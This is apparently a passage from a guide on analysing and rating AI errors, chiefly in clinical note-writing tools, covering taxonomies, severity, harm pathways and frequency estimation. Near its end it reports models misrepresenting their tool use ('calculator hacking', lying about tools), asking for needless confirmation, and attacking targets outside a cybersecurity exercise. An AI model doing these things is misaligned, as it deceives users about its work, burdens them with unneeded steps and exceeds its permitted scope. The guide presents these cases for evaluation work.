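Labellers without common definitions agree much less. In *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), two people labelled 168 faults in document files in their own words. One used 22 labels and the other 120. Even after the researchers merged synonyms, the two agreed on only 41% of the faults, with a kappa of 0.34. Li and colleagues began with a similar kappa, between 0.3 and 0.4, and then rewrote their definitions and boundary rules. A later check with a newly trained second labeller gave kappas from 0.61 to 0.79. The training may explain part of the gain, but a team can copy both the training and the rewriting. After each revision, the team should label new outputs, because labellers remember the old ones.

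Kappa is hard to interpret for rare errors. Suppose that the clinicians now read 100 notes for omitted allergies. Both flag the same 2 notes, each flags 4 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 90. They agree on 92% of the notes, but kappa is only 0.29, because two people who each flag 6% of notes would agree on 89% by chance. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.91 for the same notes. A plain count is more informative than either figure. Of the 10 notes that at least one clinician flagged, both flagged 2. This proportion is the Jaccard index, which *Unreliable in Practice?* used for errors that can occur together in one output.

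### Symptom or cause

If a draft gives a dose as 50 milligrams instead of 15, the team could label the error by its symptom, "wrong dose", or by its cause, "misheard number". Researchers and developers disagree about which to use. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025), a developer's account of the method, recommends recording only the behaviour at this stage. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that read text in images, had labellers classify each error by its root cause.

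Labels based on causes are more useful for repairs than labels based on symptoms. For example, when an agent's request to an outside service fails, the agent may have invented part of the request, or the service may be down. In the largest cluster of GitHub failures that Li and colleagues examined, 61% came from outside the agent. But the cause is often unknown when someone first reads the output, and the doctor sees only the symptom. The team should therefore define each row of the error register by its symptom and fill in the cause once somebody has found it.

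An output can also fit several error types. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested 12 models on mathematics problems in 11 languages. An AI judge looked for evidence of each error type, and a program then checked the types in a fixed order and kept the first match. Half of the 1,546 failures showed evidence of more than one type. The share assigned to one type, in which a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it, ranged from 26% to 76% depending only on the order of the checks. A team can keep the order from affecting its results by giving each output every label that fits and counting them all.

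### General lists and the tumour-board taxonomy

Starting from a published list of error types saves time. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists 15 types for any application, from false statements to failures of outside tools. For a clinic-note tool, the categories from CREOLA, a study of AI-written clinical notes, fit the task better.

General lists leave gaps, however. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, had AI models derive a separate list of error types for each of six kinds of task. On average, two lists shared only 14% of their types, or 50% when the researchers grouped the types into broad families. A team can therefore reasonably take its broad families from a general list, but it has to write most of the specific types itself.

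A general list of error types can also classify useful additions as errors. At a molecular tumour board, specialists recommend cancer treatment on the basis of genetic findings, and their reports are too technical for most patients. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, tested language models that rewrite these reports in plain German. Existing schemes classified anything absent from the source as an error, but patients need explanations that a report for doctors leaves out. The researchers therefore wrote a taxonomy in which each error has a type, a scope and a severity.

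| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Type | *Factual* (contradicts the report or medical knowledge), *omission*, *noise* (unnecessary or misleading content), *language* |
| Scope | *Internal* (concerns the board's report), *external* (concerns general medical background) |
| Severity | *Minor* (no effect on safety), *major* (the patient may misunderstand, but direct harm is unlikely), *critical* (risks harm) |

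Leaving out a recommended therapy is an internal omission. Failing to explain what a biomarker is would be an external omission, but explaining it correctly is not an error.

After a training session and five practice drafts, seven cancer specialists applied the taxonomy to 50 drafts by one model. For each of 25 cases, the model wrote one draft from instructions alone and another after also seeing text an expert had written for a different patient. The median number of errors per draft was similar, at 2.0 without the example and 2.5 with it. But 10 of the 25 drafts written with the example contained a critical error, compared with 5 written without it. In some drafts the model had copied material from the example, including a drug that was wrong for the patient.

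The difference between 5 and 10 was not statistically significant. The copying is better evidence, because the specialists could see where the wrong content came from. Automatic scores based on similarity to expert texts improved with the example, so a team relying on those scores would have chosen the more dangerous instructions. Pakull and colleagues also report near-perfect agreement on critical errors, with an AC1 of 0.94. As with the omitted allergies, much of that agreement probably comes from the many paragraphs in which neither doctor saw a critical error.

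### How finely to divide, and how well language models sort

*MedError* is a much finer classification. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took four existing programs that extract facts from hospital records, such as whether a patient has fallen or is delirious, and ran them on 4,237 notes. They collected 1,187 errors (480 missed facts and 707 false ones) and sorted them into 25 classes. The classes suggest repairs by identifying causes. For example, the programs often missed that a patient needed help moving from bed to chair because the notes only implied it, and they reported false falls because "fall" has several meanings. But having so many classes makes errors hard to label consistently. Agreement among trained labellers was 0.60 in the first phase and 0.68 in the second.

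Language models also did better with fewer classes. Liu and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The best of six models, GPT-4o, scored 0.51 with 26 predefined classes and 0.64 with 15. Today's far stronger models show the same pattern. In Cemri and colleagues' study, a panel of four newer models agreed with human experts with a kappa of 0.73 on three broad areas of failure and about 0.34 on 20 detailed types.

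A model may agree poorly with human labellers because the labellers also disagree with each other, or because it was given different instructions. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), which sorted agents' errors into 17 categories, GPT-5.6-sol agreed with two human labellers slightly more than they agreed with each other (kappa 0.54 versus 0.47). Beesetty's AI judge at first hardly agreed with native speakers about which answers showed the dropped detail. When the same model received the instructions the people had used, its kappa with one group of them rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the 0.66 between the two groups.

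Rare error types remain a problem. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that models labelled common translation errors fairly well but scored zero on many rare ones, such as wrongly formatted currency. Human labellers also often disagreed about these. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends checking a model against 100 to 200 human-labelled examples for each error type before letting it label outputs unsupervised. If 50 of those examples had to contain an error that occurs in one note in 200, someone would have to read about 10,000 notes to find them.

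A sensible compromise is to have a model suggest labels and let people make the final decision. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels with supporting evidence for long records of coding agents' work, and two people checked each record and set the final labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.78 and 0.94, although seeing the same suggestions may have made them more likely to agree. Models can also propose groupings, but people need to check these too. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts complaints about "lag" under "performance issues", so that nobody sees how many users find the product slow.

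The team should split an error type when its parts differ in severity, in how easily users notice them, or in how the team would fix them. "Omission" is too broad a type for the clinic-note tool, because a missing allergy and a missing hobby differ in all three ways. Separate types for missing penicillin and aspirin allergies would add labelling work without changing what the team does about the errors.

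### Equal failure rates with different profiles

Once a team has sorted the errors, it can compare systems by error type. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 54 difficult emergency cases, three times each, and two emergency physicians scored the answers. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each failed in 7.6% of evaluations, but with a different mix of error types.

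| Kind of case | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |
| Misleading first findings | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 5 of 72 (6.9%) |
| Harm caused by earlier treatment | 2 of 33 (6.1%) | 2 of 33 (6.1%) |
| All | 13 of 171 (7.6%) | 13 of 171 (7.6%) |

Each of these differences amounts to two answers, which chance could easily produce, so a hospital choosing between these models would need many more cases. If the differences are real, a hospital that sees many rare diseases should prefer Gemini 3 Pro, and one worried about misleading first impressions should prefer DeepSeek R1. The table shows what a team should look for.

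### Looking for subgroups where errors concentrate

The rows in that table describe the patients' cases, not what was wrong with the answers. Sorting by input can reveal *subgroups* in which a system fails unusually often. The simplest method is to record facts about each input, such as the patient's age, the length of the visit and the number of speakers, and compare error rates between groups. Software can also look for groups nobody thought to record, by clustering inputs with similar content and picking out clusters with many errors. Someone then has to read those inputs and work out what they have in common.

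A high error rate in one subgroup may come from the test itself. Beesetty's AI judge reported the dropped detail 1.8 times as often as native speakers did. When he split the results by problem, much of the excess came from one set of two problems, where the ratio was 4.2, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. The Bengali and Chinese translations in that set lacked a necessary clause, so the models had solved a different problem from the one in the answer key. Reference answers can also be faulty. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three researchers reviewed 127 apparent errors by models that interpret images, and at least two of the three judged the reference answer bad or ambiguous in 20 cases. The sample deliberately included many suspect questions, so the share would be lower in general.

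Subgroups can also look bad by chance. Suppose the clinic-note tool makes an error in 10% of notes of every kind, and the team compares 20 groups of 15 notes. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one group will have four or more errors, an apparent rate of 27% or higher. The team should therefore treat a suspicious subgroup as a hypothesis and test it on new recordings. It also shouldn't define groups by how well the system did on them. Liu and colleagues found larger gaps between models on hard cases, but they had classed cases as hard because the models scored badly on them, and they acknowledge that this may be circular.

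### When the list stops growing

A team normally stops reading when new outputs yield no new error types, a point qualitative researchers call *saturation*. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of unnoticed failures in AI-written code, stopped after two consecutive batches of 50 records without a new type. This rule easily misses rare errors. A type that occurs in one output in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing in 100 outputs (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

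A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next fault will be of an unseen type. That chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of faults found. If a random sample of notes contains 80 faults, and six types appear only once, the chance is about 6/80, or 7.5%. The formula doesn't measure how harmful the unseen types are.

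Another check is to stop changing the list of error types and apply it to new failures. Li and colleagues did this with 69 failures from later studies, and 68 fitted. Their list includes catch-all types, which make a good fit easier, and they don't claim that it is complete. The types found also depend heavily on the source. Their 397 failures from the literature included no input-formatting errors, but their GitHub collection had 65. Someone who read only the literature could have reached saturation without seeing an input-formatting error.

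Some errors are intermittent. In the emergency study, each model attempted each case three times. In 34 combinations of model and case, the model gave at least one dangerous answer, but in 31 of those it did so in only one or two attempts. A team that runs each recording through the tool once will miss some of these errors, so it should run at least the high-risk recordings more than once.

Readers also miss some kinds of error however many outputs they read. Someone who compares drafts only with the transcript, for instance, will keep missing misheard doses. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave their list of error patterns to ten more scientists, the list appeared to help them notice subtle inventions and citation errors they had overlooked. The list from the design can help in the same way if readers use it for a second pass after writing their own notes.

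Even a careful search before release misses some errors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that the company's earlier evaluations had missed. If a team has predicted an error from the design but no reader has found it, the team should therefore keep it in the register, with an entry such as "not seen in 300 notes".

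## Tracing each error to its harm and rating severity

Once a team has a list of error types, it can work out how each could harm someone. The harm column of its risk table needs a particular injury or loss, such as "allergic reaction that closes her throat". The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, regularly sees risk tables with entries whose severity nobody can rate, such as "harm to patients", "defective product" or "expensive rectification".

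### Writing the pathway link by link

A usable harm pathway answers five questions. The answers below are for an invented case in which the draft reverses a finding.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the error? | A lorry driver reported a blackout, and the signed note says "no blackouts" |
| Who acts on it? | Another doctor, who fills in the medical form for his licence |
| What does that person do differently? | She certifies him fit to drive, when she would otherwise have sent him for tests |
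| Who suffers, and how? | He blacks out at the wheel, and he or people in other vehicles die |
| Can anyone reverse it? | The authority can withdraw the licence, but nobody can undo a crash |

Teams skip the third question most often. If the doctor would have done the same with a correct note, the error does no harm through the doctor's action, but the team should check who else reads the note before rating the error as low severity.

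Most errors don't lead to harm. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI system that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of consultations included a harmful recommendation, and clinicians followed 59% of these at least in part. In 1,000 consultations, that makes 78 harmful recommendations, about 46 of them followed. A follow-up review found no patient who had come to harm as a result. This is reassuring about how often harmful advice injures a patient, although a review can miss slow or rare injuries. It doesn't lower the severity of recommending the wrong drug, because severity depends on how bad the injury is when one does occur.

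### One wrong dose in two settings

Suppose a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" of liquid morphine, and the draft says "fifty". How bad this is depends on who uses the text.

In one clinic, the tool also writes a letter for the patient to take home. If the letter gives the wrong dose and she pours out 25 millilitres instead of 7.5, the overdose could stop her breathing. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* is the plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents for patients. It requires the treating physician to check every document and includes wrong dosages among the errors to record.

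In another clinic, software searches the notes for patients who take morphine so that a nurse can invite them for a yearly review. The search uses only the name of the drug, so a wrong dose doesn't affect who it finds. If the drug name is misspelt, the patient at home still knows which bottle to use, but the search misses her and she gets no review. The team therefore has to rate severity separately for each use of the output, and an error type may need two rows.

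Even within one kind of document, the ratings vary. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, which Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe, physicians rated errors in drafts of their own notes from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm). These are some of their examples about doses and medication instructions:

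| Rating | Error in the draft |
|---|---|
| 0 | The draft attributes the doctor's remark about a dose to the patient's parent |
| 2 | "Take for one month" replaces a conditional instruction to continue |
| 3 | The draft adds an instruction, contrary to the plan, to raise the dose if symptoms improve |
| 4 | The treatment plan gives an improper dose |
| 5 | The draft wrongly tells the patient to continue her current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug |

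Some of this spread probably reflects differences between the physicians, since each rated only their own notes. But a register with a single row for "medication error" would still combine harmless mistakes with dangerous ones.

### Building the scale

Most severity scales combine the degree of injury, whether the person recovers, and sometimes the number of people hurt. The safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* uses all three. This is a shortened version of its table:

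| Category | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | | Death, permanent incapacity, or severe injury without early recovery |
| Major | Death, permanent incapacity, or severe injury without early recovery | Severe injury with early recovery |
| Considerable | Severe injury with early recovery | Minor injury without early recovery |
| Significant | Minor injury without early recovery | Minor injury with early recovery, or inconvenience |
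| Minor | Minor injury with early recovery, or inconvenience | |

On this scale, one death from penicillin is "major", but on the US military scale it would be "catastrophic". Readers comparing two analyses should therefore go by the definitions rather than the labels. The World Health Organization's scale avoids the problem by using plainer classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used this scale to rate 259 deliberately wrong medical recommendations and judged that 13 would do no harm.

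For software, "several patients" justifies the higher severity category when a single fault can hurt many people at once, such as an update that triples every dose in one day's notes. If the tool occasionally garbles a dose and this hurts one patient in March and another in June, the number of patients belongs in the occurrence column, because raising the severity as well would count it twice.

The Johner Institute advises manufacturers to add examples from their own device to each severity class, which makes later ratings easier. Teams may also need classes for harms other than injury, such as loss of money, privacy or liberty. Whether the harm can be reversed matters for these classes too, as with the mistakes of OpenAI's web agent Operator in the worked examples.

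### Assuming that nobody corrects the error

Taylor and colleagues asked how much harm an error could do "if it was not corrected". This wording keeps severity separate from detectability. Suppose a draft gives a dose 100 times too high, and a rater lowers the severity score because any doctor would notice. The team then gives the error a good detectability score for the same reason, which counts the same safeguard twice. If the clinic later halves the time for review, both scores will be wrong, but the team will probably update only detectability.

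As in STPA, raters assume that every later check fails, including the pharmacist and the label on the morphine bottle. They shouldn't also imagine a string of unrelated disasters, which would make almost any error fatal. Raters can be told to assume that the next person acts on the output as written and that the patient is someone the tool will ordinarily be used for. If the worst plausible result differs greatly from the usual one, as with an allergy that usually causes a rash but can kill, the team can record both and base the severity rating on the worst.

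### Choosing the raters

People who rate an error should know the steps from error to harm that they are rating. A pharmacist or receptionist knows what staff do with a note, and a physician knows what a wrong dose does to a patient. Developers can explain the error, but they shouldn't rate the severity of the injury. The Johner Institute recommends that a physician assess the last step, where the patient is harmed, and that a risk manager record the judgement.

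As with disputed omissions, the team needs a rule for combining raters' judgements. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) averaged four doctors' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 and treated 4 or above as serious. An error that two doctors rate 5 and two rate 2 therefore averages 3.5 and doesn't count as serious. Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if three physicians agreed, and otherwise moved it down a class. If each physician independently recognises 80% of the truly severe errors, all three will agree on only 51% of them (0.8³). Requiring agreement is a cautious way to compare AI systems, but it is unsafe for an error register. The team should keep the highest rating until the raters have discussed it, because they may have imagined different pathways from the error to harm.

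A scale with fewer classes makes agreement easier but gives the team less information. Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, had two senior clinicians sort AI models' wrong answers in Chinese medical licensing exams into high and low clinical risk. The clinicians agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.925, but the rules left them little to judge. Every diagnostic error counted as high risk, and so did every error about a child, a pregnant woman or an elderly patient. Between 47% and 66% of each model's errors were rated high risk, which is too many for a team to know where to start.

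Raters also need to consider the harm a system can do by leaving something out. Wu and colleagues had physicians rate the harm of not taking each appropriate action. By this measure, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher share than for the advice of any AI system they tested.

### People who never see the output

The drivers near the lorry have no chance to correct the note. The NHS table counts "patients affected", so a team that followed it literally would leave these drivers out. The team should count everyone who could be hurt.

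In social work, the person at risk from an error is often the one the record describes. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, reports on research with 39 social workers in 17 local authorities who had used AI transcription tools. One said a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never mentioned it. If she hadn't caught the error, other professionals might have made decisions about the client based on a false record. Errors can also do harm years later, when people use these records to understand events in their own lives and to seek redress.

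### Errors that fall unevenly on groups

Some errors are visible only when a team compares groups. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, from the London School of Economics, describes AI summaries of case notes in which words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often for men than for women. The summaries more often left out similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. A social worker who reads one woman's summary would see nothing odd, but across a council, women could receive less care than men with the same needs. A team can test for this by changing only the patient's sex in an input and comparing the outputs. The register should then give occurrence separately for each group.

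Errors may be more common in the notes of the patients they would harm most. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who used ambient AI tools, 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% when the patient had a complex medical history. These figures reflect doctors' impressions rather than measured error rates. A frail patient who takes nine drugs and comes with her daughter fits both descriptions, and a wrong dose is more dangerous for her than for a healthy adult.

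### Small errors that add up

In the same survey, 52% of the doctors who used the tools called the errors insignificant or minor, with no effect on patient care. Each error may be minor on its own, but repeated errors can add up to serious harm. Suppose a patient mentions at three visits that her clothes have become a little loose, and each note leaves it out as small talk. Together, the omissions hide a steady weight loss that could have led to an early cancer diagnosis. A team that rates errors one at a time will miss this, so it should add a row for repeated omissions of the same symptom and rate the whole series.

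A type of error that is rarely serious can still produce most of the serious errors if it is common enough. Draper and colleagues ran eight acted consultations through seven note-writing tools. Only 5.3% of the omissions were serious, compared with 18.8% of the invented statements and 17.6% of the other factual mistakes. But omissions made up 84% of all errors, so they accounted for 60% of the serious ones.

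### Does the frequency of hallucination track clinical risk?

Developers often report how many answers contain a hallucination, meaning something that no source supports. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested whether that figure is a good guide to clinical risk. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Forty-five of the questions included something that doesn't exist, such as an invented bracket system, so any detailed answer that accepted it had to be wrong. A program looked up the citations in two databases.

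They then sorted the hallucinations by what a clinician who believed them would do. They called an invented treatment protocol clinical because it could change the treatment. An invented appliance would waste time, and an untraceable citation would make the answer harder to check. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained some hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained a clinical one. In 78 of the 449, the only fault was a citation that the program had failed to look up.

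| Model | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with a clinical one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

Much of the spread in the middle column comes from citations. Llama gave 10.8 citations per answer, and the program could not find 49% of them. Claude gave 3.0 per answer, and the program could not find 16% of them.

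Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently, but in their results only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 swap ranks. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 percentage points on the overall measure to 6 on the clinical one. In relative terms it grows, because Llama produced 1.4 times as many answers with any hallucination as Claude, and 1.6 times as many with a clinical one. No difference between two models on the clinical measure was statistically reliable, and the test had only a 56% chance of detecting a real gap of 6 points. The study is good evidence that the overall rate greatly overstates how many answers could change a treatment, but weak evidence that choosing a model by that rate leads to the wrong choice.

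The 13% also depends on the questions. Clinical hallucinations appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with an invented element and 1.8% of the others, partly because the rules allowed an "invented protocol" only in the first group. If 5% of a clinic's questions rested on a false premise, instead of the study's 45%, the same rates would give about 3% (0.05 × 26.7 + 0.95 × 1.8). The severity classes were the researchers' own, and no outside clinician rated the answers. Under six alternative definitions, the clinical share ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%.

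### Equal error rates with different tails

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, compared the severity of different models' errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of errors of severity M or higher, *a* sets the overall number, and *b* describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Each step up the scale divides the number by 10ᵇ. In this invented example, both models make 1,000 errors of severity 1 or more:

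| | Model A (a = 4.0, b = 1.0) | Model B (a = 3.6, b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or more | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Severity 2 or more | 100 | 251 |
| Severity 3 or more | 10 | 63 |

Model B makes six times as many errors of severity 3 or more, although the error rates are the same.

Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had other AI models score the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication). His main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both erred on about 59% of questions but had slopes of 0.66 and 1.12. His appendix gives them almost identical counts of errors of severity 3 or more, at 4,261 and 4,260 per million questions, although the formula predicts that DeepSeek would make severe errors far more often. One likely reason is that he fitted each line only above a cut-off chosen for that model. In the full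 results the cut-off was 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so the slopes describe different parts of the scale.

The counts give a better example. Mistral-Medium-3 and Qwen3-Next-80B also both erred on about 59% of questions, but Mistral made 7,574 errors of severity 3 or more per million answers and Qwen made 3,252. Each model answered about 4,000 questions, so these rates correspond to roughly 30 and 13 answers. Those numbers are small for comparing a pair picked from 210 possible pairs.

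In a pilot with 100 answers, the AI judges also rated about five times as many answers severe as a human rater did, so the absolute rates are probably too high. They were better at ranking, and their order of 15 models by slope correlated at 0.89 with the order from three human raters. When Wang merged the nine severity levels into five, the number most clinical scales use, the ranking by slope mostly did not hold. The study also left out proprietary models and models trained to reason at length, so its results may not apply to today's strongest systems.

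Wang's scale measures how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it does. A wrong year for a major event scores 2 even in a court filing, while an invented book scores 4 even if the reader only wanted something to read over the weekend. A team preparing to deploy a system should rate severity for its own use and report the number of errors in each class, since others can check those counts against the outputs.

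## Estimating how often each error will occur

The register lists a 2% rate of omitted allergies, based on 6 omissions in 300 test consultations. Whether that rate holds in the clinic depends on which consultations made up the 300, how much chance affected the count, and how closely the test consultations resembled real ones.

### Denominators, intervals and samples

In all 300 consultations, the patient mentioned an allergy. If patients mention one in only one consultation in 20, the error rate per note is only 0.1%, so the entry has to state its denominator. For a chatbot, the denominator is often either replies or conversations. If one reply in 1,000 contains an error, a conversation of ten replies has about a 1% chance of containing one.

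Another 300 consultations would probably not produce exactly six omissions. A *95% confidence interval* accounts for this variation by giving a range, calculated with a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. For 6 omissions in 300 consultations, the interval is 0.7% to 4.3%, so in 10,000 consultations with an allergy, the tool might omit the allergy about 70 to 430 times. If the team would accept 70 omissions but not 430, it needs more data. Four times as many consultations would roughly halve the interval's width. For example, 24 omissions in 1,200 would give 1.3% to 3.0%.

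This calculation treats each consultation as independent. If ten doctors supply 30 consultations each, one who mumbles can cause many errors. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of consultations per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's consultations are. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.05, the 300 consultations give about as much information as 122 independent ones.

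If a sample contains a larger share of difficult cases than real use does, the team can correct for this by weighting each group's error rate by its share of real use. Suppose relatives attend 5% of visits, but the team tests 500 visits with relatives and 500 without, and finds 20 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. The pooled error rate is 2.5%, while the weighted rate is 1.15% (0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1%).

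### The rule of three

Some rows of the register will have an entry such as "not seen in 300 notes". That doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent notes are all free of the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*.

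| Cases without an error | Upper 95% limit | Errors per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

Here too, the denominator is the number of cases in which the error could occur. If patients mentioned an allergy in only 15 of the 300 notes and no omitted allergies were found, the limit is 18%, not 1%. The 3/n shortcut gives 20% because it is less accurate for small samples. Finding a single error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The rule also assumes that the reader or automatic grader checking the outputs recognises every error. If they recognise only half, the limit when no errors are found doubles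 to 6/n.

### Why difficult tests don't give frequencies

Few teams can check 100,000 consultations, so they may use tests that try to provoke errors instead. Such tests can show that an error is possible and whether a repair has worked. But their error rates are not reliable estimates of how often the error will occur in real use, because the test's writer chose how often the difficult conditions occur, and in real use that depends on the users.

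OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Neither figure shows how often this would happen in real use, because nobody knows how often real instructions fail to say whether internet access is allowed.

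OpenAI also tests its models on "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives both the test results and the rates in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in response to 21.0% of the relevant challenging prompts and disallowed sexual content in response to 6.7%. In ordinary use, the rates were 63 and 110 per 100,000 replies. The test rates were therefore about 330 times too high for harassment and about 60 times too high for sexual content, so no single conversion factor could correct both. Harassment was also more common than sexual content in the test, although it was less common in ordinary use.

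### Simulating a deployment

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to forecast frequencies directly by replaying real conversations with a new model. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
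4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is the most unusual, because developers rarely publish a forecast that others can later find to be wrong.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven concerned disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, API use, and conversations with attached files, so the rates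 don't cover those uses.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set, so the forecasts behind them were blind but not made strictly in advance.

### What the simulation predicted well

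A developer first wants to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Among categories whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

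Three of the six misses from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not show a change. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still did better, but the margin is uncertain with so few cases.

The forecast rates were also broadly the right size. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The correlation is less informative than the median error because some of these behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so a method can get a high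 correlation just by telling the common ones from the rare ones. Even if every forecast were ten times too high, the correlation would be perfect.

The automatic search for new misbehaviour succeeded once, when researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1. It found what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do sums but presented this as a web search. The behaviour was fairly common, so finding it shows little about whether the automatic search would find rare misbehaviour.

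For GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new behaviours. They assumed that the search would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. On those assumptions, they could rule out any new type of behaviour that occurs in more than about 0.003% of conversations. By the rule of three, ruling out a single known error at that rate would take 100,000 conversations, about a seventh as many, if a checker could recognise the error at first sight.

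### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest forecast is that error rates will not change. Williams and colleagues predicted that their simulation would be more accurate than this forecast, but for GPT-5.4 it was not. The table gives the rates for seven of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
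| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team scored each forecast with this formula:

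loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

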